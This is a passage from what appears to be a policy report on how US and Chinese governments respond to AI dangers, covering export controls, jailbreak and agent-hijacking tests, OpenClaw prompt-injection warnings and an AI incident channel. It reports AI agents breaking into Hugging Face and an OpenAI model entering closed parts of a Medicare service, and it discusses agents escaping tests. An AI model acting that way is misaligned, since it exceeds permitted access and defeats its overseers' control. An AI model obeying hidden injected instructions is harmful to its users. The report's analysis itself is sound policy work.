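The order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the department let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department did so because the White House had been reassured that bad actors would find it harder to get past the guardrails. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI, under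 similar pressure, at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved.

The order is poor evidence that Washington saw a shared danger, even though it was costly for an American developer. Officials treated foreigners' access to the model as the danger and responded with an export control. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes the order as a major escalation of American efforts to hold back foreign adversaries' AI, since earlier controls had covered chips and chipmaking tools. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order by saying "America First. Always."

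However, the order mostly took the models from Americans and users in friendly countries, because Anthropic had already barred Chinese companies.

Chen's article raises the same difficulty. He wanted more party control over AI and stricter government supervision, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents as a call for a comprehensive system of prevention. These measures would affect Chinese developers, but a rule written to keep hostile rumours off Chinese phones does not show that Beijing has learned anything from an American failure.

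Washington also tries to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and America's civilian cyber agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of "distilling" American models on a large scale since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, an Associated Press report, quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's reply that the charge showed American "anxiety and double standards". Anthropic had earlier told American lawmakers that three Chinese firms had generated more than 16 million interactions with Claude. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* links that complaint to the American threat of sanctions and Chinese counter-threat in July.

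This dispute affects how Beijing receives warnings about AI. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he said it would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Chinese official who agreed with Amodei about the danger would still have had to reject part of what he proposed.

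### One weakness, two descriptions

The Commerce Department published test results on jailbreaks in Chinese models nine months before it acted on a jailbreak in an American one. CAISI, the testing centre in the department's standards institute, NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for such evaluations that July, including checks on whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese state's views. According to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, the evaluation called the Chinese models "adversary AI".

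NIST's summary covers DeepSeek's weaker performance and higher cost before safety. GovConExec, an American trade publication, reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. It also reports that agents built on DeepSeek were twelve times as likely to be hijacked, meaning that they obeyed instructions an attacker had hidden in something they read. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

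| | DeepSeek's models, September 2025 | Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Complied with most jailbroken requests | One reported jailbreak, which found minor flaws |
| Officials' concern | Americans relying on a defective foreign product | Foreigners and bad actors misusing a powerful American product |
| Remedy | Advice to use American models | Ban on all foreign users, until Anthropic gave assurances |

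The two weaknesses differ greatly in degree, and the American criticism of DeepSeek has substance. But a determined attacker can try more than once. Suppose that each new jailbreak has an independent 8% chance of getting a request past an American model. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.92ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 57% after ten attempts and 94%, DeepSeek's figure for a single attempt, after thirty-four. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one trick will often refuse similar ones. A company can also close the account of someone who keeps trying, although this doesn't stop a person who has downloaded an open-weight model. The calculation still supports Anthropic's point that safeguards make misuse harder but don't prevent it, which is true of models from both countries.

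Lutnick presented CAISI's results as a reason to buy American, although CAISI could have described them as showing a problem on which American models have made more progress.

CAISI's later work is more technical. NIST reports that DeepSeek V4 roughly matched American models on the tests its developer chose, but lagged behind them on a set of tests that CAISI had fixed in advance. NIST's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face had used after the July breach, describes attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI tried 31 published attacks and used whichever worked best against each model, so that a weak choice of attack would not make a model look safe. Z.ai had reported no results on such attacks. A Chinese engineer who trusted the source could learn a good deal from these findings.

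### OpenClaw: a foreign program on Chinese computers

Chinese regulators responded to the same hijacking weakness when OpenClaw exposed Chinese users to it. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that lets an AI model operate someone's computer, read their email and manage their files. It became extremely popular in China in early 2026, and many people there ran it with Chinese models.

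In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of the agent could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks, and told organisations to check whether outsiders could reach their copies over the internet. In March the national computer emergency centre warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to trick the agent into giving away passwords, or publish add-ons containing malicious code. It also warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important data. Around the same time, government agencies, state-owned companies and large banks told staff not to install the agent on office computers.

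The authorities didn't treat OpenClaw as a foreign failure. Their advice covered permissions, passwords and add-ons, and most of it would apply to a Chinese agent with the same access. Some local governments, including a district of Shenzhen, were meanwhile offering subsidies to businesses that built on OpenClaw, so the official response was to keep using the technology but restrict it in sensitive places.

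American and Chinese officials had described much the same flaw about six months apart. Lutnick took it to show that foreign AI was unsafe, while China's emergency centre saw a danger in how people were using agents. The difference probably has more to do with who was exposed than with national character. Few American government offices ran DeepSeek, while many Chinese ones had staff who wanted OpenClaw. Steinberger's nationality may also have mattered, since it gave China no rival government to embarrass, although he had joined OpenAI in February.

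OpenClaw is weak evidence about disasters because the authorities were mostly responding to what might happen, and many of their worries were about attackers rather than ordinary malfunctions.

### Driverless cars and a thin record

Ordinary AI faults in cars have already killed people in public, so crashes are the obvious place to look for one government's reaction to an AI accident in a rival's country, but there is very little evidence of such reactions.

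On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

In December 2023 China's transport ministry issued safety guidelines for driverless public transport, including rules on human supervisors. The ministry had published a draft in August 2022, more than a year before the American accident, so the guidelines are not evidence that China learned from it.

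Chinese regulators acted quickly after an accident at home. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi electric car crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three young women. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the impact. Within three weeks, the industry ministry had called in the carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating what such systems could do. The two accidents fit Kyle Chan's argument that Beijing acts on AI safety once the problem is domestic well, but they also differ in other ways. Three people died in Anhui, while the pedestrian in San Francisco survived, and ordinary Chinese drivers were already using systems like Xiaomi's.

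The United States and China have restricted each other's cars because they feared spying or sabotage, not in response to faults. China limited the use of Teslas at military sites in 2021 because of their cameras. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned Chinese software for connected and self-driving cars because an adversary might use it to collect data or take control of the vehicles. With these restrictions, few Chinese vehicles would use the same software as American robotaxis, so Chinese regulators might learn little that applied to their own roads from a terrible robotaxi accident in an American city.

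The thin record tentatively suggests that ordinary AI faults do not readily persuade rival governments of a shared danger. If they did, at least one regulator would probably have cited a foreign fault when introducing a rule at home, as China's aviation regulator did after the second 737 MAX crash. But governments may study foreign accidents without announcing it, and an engineer in a Chinese ministry could easily have read California's documents on Cruise. The accidents have also been small.

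### Whether terrorists would change the pattern

In most of the misuse cases above, each side suspected the other's government, so those cases cannot show how rivals would react to misuse by terrorists. By October 2026, no terrorist group was known to have caused a large disaster with AI. Martin notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since the Five Eyes warning, without a matching rise in cyberattacks.

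In a smaller case from September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search automatically for software flaws and had found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. The group had no known link to a state, and Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. If criminals had bought those flaws and used them to black out an American city, officials in Washington would have had to decide whether the two students were acting for Beijing. Jervis's Samoan example suggests that many would assume they were.

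Beijing might make the same assumption about an attack on China. Chen wrote of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives", making little distinction between a lone attacker and a foreign government.

After September 2001, governments quickly agreed to act against terrorists' money and movements, and they could do the same again. Agreeing on what to do about the AI model would be harder. If terrorists had used an American model through the company's servers, Washington could cut off foreign users within hours, as it did in June over a much smaller problem. After that cutoff, the first users the Commerce Department readmitted were American organisations protecting American infrastructure, so Beijing would see the United States keeping for itself a tool that defenders also need. A Chinese power company looking for the flaw the terrorists had used would have to rely on Chinese models.

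If the terrorists had used a Chinese open-weight model, no government could withdraw it, and the dispute over publishing such models would start again. In either case, the two governments could hunt the terrorists together while arguing about who should be allowed to have the model.

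## What governments have written and signed about shared AI danger

That argument would go better if the two governments had settled beforehand which AI dangers they share. Both have named some of these dangers in writing since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### China's list of risks

China's main official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator, and expanded it a year later. It is not legally binding.

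The framework covers misuse, accident and misalignment, though it uses different terms for them. On misuse, the 2024 edition lists the risks that AI could assist terrorism and other crimes, and that it could help untrained people obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. On accidents, it lists model faults such as unreliable output and decisions that nobody can explain.

According to The Straits Times, China's AI Safety Governance Framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might happen after a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and it adopted a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

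Neither edition blames these dangers on a foreign country. The drafters were willing to criticise other countries, and the 2024 edition accuses unnamed ones of disrupting the AI supply chain with export restrictions, but they described AI that fails or escapes as a problem of the technology. Chinese officials had therefore published an interpretation of misalignment as a shared danger almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, without a disaster to prompt them.

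Xi's call for human control, made on 17 July 2026, also came before OpenAI admitted that breach. He told the authorities to watch the "intrinsic and derivative risks" of AI. These terms are close to headings in the 2025 framework, so he was probably repeating settled policy.

The AI agent rules that the CAC and other bodies issued in May are better evidence than the speech, because they set requirements for Chinese companies. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI companies, though its standards allow developers to commission outside assessments.

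### What American officials call a common problem

The US federal government has no comparable list. Its main policy paper of 2025, America's AI Action Plan, is subtitled "Winning the Race" and deals with the three kinds in different places. It asks officials to test American models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons of mass destruction, and to test adversaries' models for backdoors and malicious behaviour. It says that developers poorly understand how their systems work, and calls for research on controlling those systems, partly so that the armed forces can rely on them. It proposes no joint work with China on any of this, and one of its aims is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

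Trump made a partial exception for biological weapons. At the UN in September 2025, he proposed an AI system to help check whether countries were obeying the Biological Weapons Convention.

Nine months later, in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a Chinese lead as the main AI danger (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The breach was not yet public. By the end of September he was suggesting topics for talks with Beijing. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, these included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

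Bessent's topics, the closest thing to an American list of shared dangers, cover misalignment and misuse by terrorists but not ordinary accidents.

| Danger | Chinese framework, 2024 and 2025 | American statements, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | A risk of the technology | A common problem, above all with biological weapons |
| Accident | Flaws in models and data | A research problem at home, a defective product when the model is Chinese |
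| Misalignment | A future possibility in 2024, with its own principle from 2025 | A research problem in 2025, a possible topic for talks in 2026 |

The table has no row for misuse by a government because neither side calls it a shared danger. Each accuses the other of it, as Anthropic's spying case and Chen Yixin's article on Mythos showed.

Accidents may be missing from Bessent's list because they seem too minor for a treasury secretary. The omission could be harmful, because an update agent that accidentally cuts off a foreign city is easy to mistake for an attack.

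### The agreement of September 2026

The two governments were already planning to talk about AI before the summer's incidents. In May, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said they would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters, trade negotiators had taken over most of the coordination because they met often. At the trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington, the two teams held what China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive exchanges on AI.

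The incident channel seems to be newer. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats at those September talks, about two months after OpenAI's admission. Officials were already planning the dialogue before the breach, so it is weak evidence that the breach changed anyone's mind. The channel is somewhat better evidence, because it addresses the kind of event that had just occurred.

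Each government published its own account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
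| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The wording could matter in practice, because an official who wanted to avoid reporting a clumsy update agent could argue that it was too crude to count as super intelligence.

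Neither text defines an incident or distinguishes between misuse, accident and misalignment. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The vagueness has one advantage, since Washington could send an alert about a blackout before it knew whether a gang, a faulty update or a disobedient AI agent had caused it. But either government could also decide afterwards that an embarrassing event did not count as an incident.

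*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI agreement seventh. The sixth item, on drug enforcement, has some bearing on AI misuse. It records that American and Chinese police had recently solved several drug cases together and caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. If criminals used an AI model against both countries, the two police forces would already have a way of working together, whatever their governments thought of each other's AI laboratories.

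Washington and Beijing want different things from the talks. Kratsios, the White House technology chief, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Four weeks after the summit, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This disagreement does not prove that either government is pretending to share the other's fears about AI, but it makes the dialogue unlikely to produce binding limits on developers in both countries soon.

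### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent explained the American view of the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

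Newsroom America's summary of the speech, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), says the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". On this wording, the country that built the model gives the warning. That suits an accident or a misalignment disaster, at least when the developer still runs the model and can see what it did. It suits misuse of an open-weight model much less well. A Chinese company that has published its model cannot see a gang in Ohio using it, so Beijing would have nothing to report.

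A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. China's summary did not mention the testing and human-control work that Bessent expected. The article also describes a case that shows why a threshold is hard to set. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official might reasonably call that incident minor, but a Chinese ministry probably wouldn't say the same if it found an American agent in its own health statistics.

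Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster, Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

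Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding covers far more decisions but rests on one side's account of a conversation.

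Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that nobody had worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. He expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. Such a mistake would be an accident as this report uses the word, but it would probably look like a hostile act because the system that failed would be a weapon.

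The dialogue made little visible progress in Shenzhen. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the exchange that both had promised for that month. Two days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that they would settle the details of the channel in the coming days. Reports of the presidents' meeting describe what each said about AI but mention no separate session.

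### What an early alert could change

A warning is most persuasive if it comes before the damage and includes something the other side can check. In the earlier calculation, the official in Beijing began with a 30% probability that the cause was an American operation, 50% that it was criminals and 20% that it was the model acting alone. Washington's statement after the event raised the last figure only to 33%.

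Suppose instead that Washington had sent an alert three weeks before the blackout, naming a contractor whose agents had escaped from a test and listing the network addresses they were using so that Chinese engineers could search for them. With invented numbers, the probability of such an alert might be 0.3 if the model really was loose, 0.05 if Washington was planning an attack and wanted cover, and 0.02, by coincidence, if criminals were responsible. Bayes' rule then gives a 71% chance that the model acted alone and an 18% chance that the blackout was an American operation.

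This depends on Beijing thinking that a false alert is unlikely. If the official believes that Washington would plant a cover story as readily as it would send an honest warning, both probabilities are 0.3. The chance of an operation is then 56%, nearly twice what it was before the warning. Putin made this kind of judgement when he dismissed the American warning before the Crocus attack.

Routine use could reduce that suspicion. Suppose the official initially sees a 50% chance that Washington uses the channel honestly. Suppose also that alerts about minor incidents prove accurate 95% of the time from an honest sender and 70% of the time from a manipulative one, which sends true alerts to make its lies more believable. After five accurate alerts, the probability that the sender is honest rises to about 82%. A low threshold for alerts lets Washington build this record before a catastrophe,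 while a channel reserved for catastrophes will have no record when the first one comes. But each alert also gives the rival a story about a careless American laboratory, which is a good reason for Washington to prefer a high threshold.

The channel would also make the absence of an alert count as evidence. Suppose Beijing believes that Washington would almost certainly know about a runaway model, and puts the chance that it would send an alert at 90%. If a blackout then happened without an alert, Beijing's estimate of the probability that a model had acted alone would fall from 20% to under 3%. But Washington might not have known about the model, and its later explanation would then be harder to believe than if the channel had never existed.

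Even a perfect alert can't show that Chinese models would do the same. If an alert led Beijing to see a disaster as a rival's lapse instead of a hostile act, that would be a large gain for peace, but it would not bring any Chinese laboratory under inspection.

EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that Washington and Moscow had crisis contacts during the Cold War, but that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common idea of how to respond. A technical event could therefore still look like an attack. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two sides could start by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

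### What developers need not tell their governments

A government can only share what it knows, and the evidence about an escaped AI agent is mostly in the developer's logs. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither American nor Chinese companies currently give their governments the information a channel between the two governments would need.

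No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing security problems but not to reporting them. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report breaches and attacks, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce them. The federal centre that tests models has a budget of $15 million a year and the British institute has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

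State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California would still have to pass the information to Washington, and Washington to Beijing, and the law's threshold excludes most of what happened in 2026. OpenAI claimed responsibility twelve days after its agents entered Hugging Face, and nothing in the accord would make the company disclose faster next time.

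The Chinese government's difficulty is expertise. Lee and Hedlin write that Beijing has broad authority over technology companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand to see a company's internal records. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so Beijing would learn quickly of a blackout, but not necessarily that a Chinese model had escaped from a test environment the month before.

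The objection is strongest for misalignment, because the developer may be the only party that knows an agent disobeyed. It matters less for an accident at a utility, which knows what software it was running, and for a terrorist attack, where police and intelligence agencies collect their own evidence. As things stand, the channel would carry the least information about misalignment, which most needs explaining.

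Lee and Hedlin also report that Beijing has sent officials from the CAC and the state planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, which may be a sign that it sees a shared danger. These are only discussions so far, and the motive might be to keep China's best technology from foreigners, as Washington tried to do with Fable. Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI have proposed clearing some models for full publication, releasing others in stages and holding back the most dangerous until reviewers have examined them.

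### Promises made in calm

Governments wrote all these texts before any AI catastrophe, when cooperative language was easy to use and both Xi and Trump could endorse human control without giving anything up. During his September visit Xi also wanted looser limits on chip exports, and Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

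The texts may still influence the first days after a disaster, when officials tend to reuse existing language. A Chinese regulator who wanted to call an American blackout a loss-of-control event could cite a framework that their own agency supervised, instead of inventing a position that superiors might reject. An American official has less to cite. Bessent's topics for discussion would help, but Kratsios's warning about global governance would be just as easy to cite.

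An agreement to set up a crisis channel doesn't guarantee that it will stay open or be used. In August 2022, Beijing suspended an earlier hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, although nobody had died in that crisis and neither side had accused the other of an attack. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

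In September 2026 the US and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and a working group met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Trade negotiators handle the AI channel, so it might survive a dispute between the militaries but be disrupted by one about tariffs. If Beijing suspended the channel during a dispute over Taiwan, a warning about an escaped AI agent would have to go through an embassy, or the news would first appear in a company's press release.
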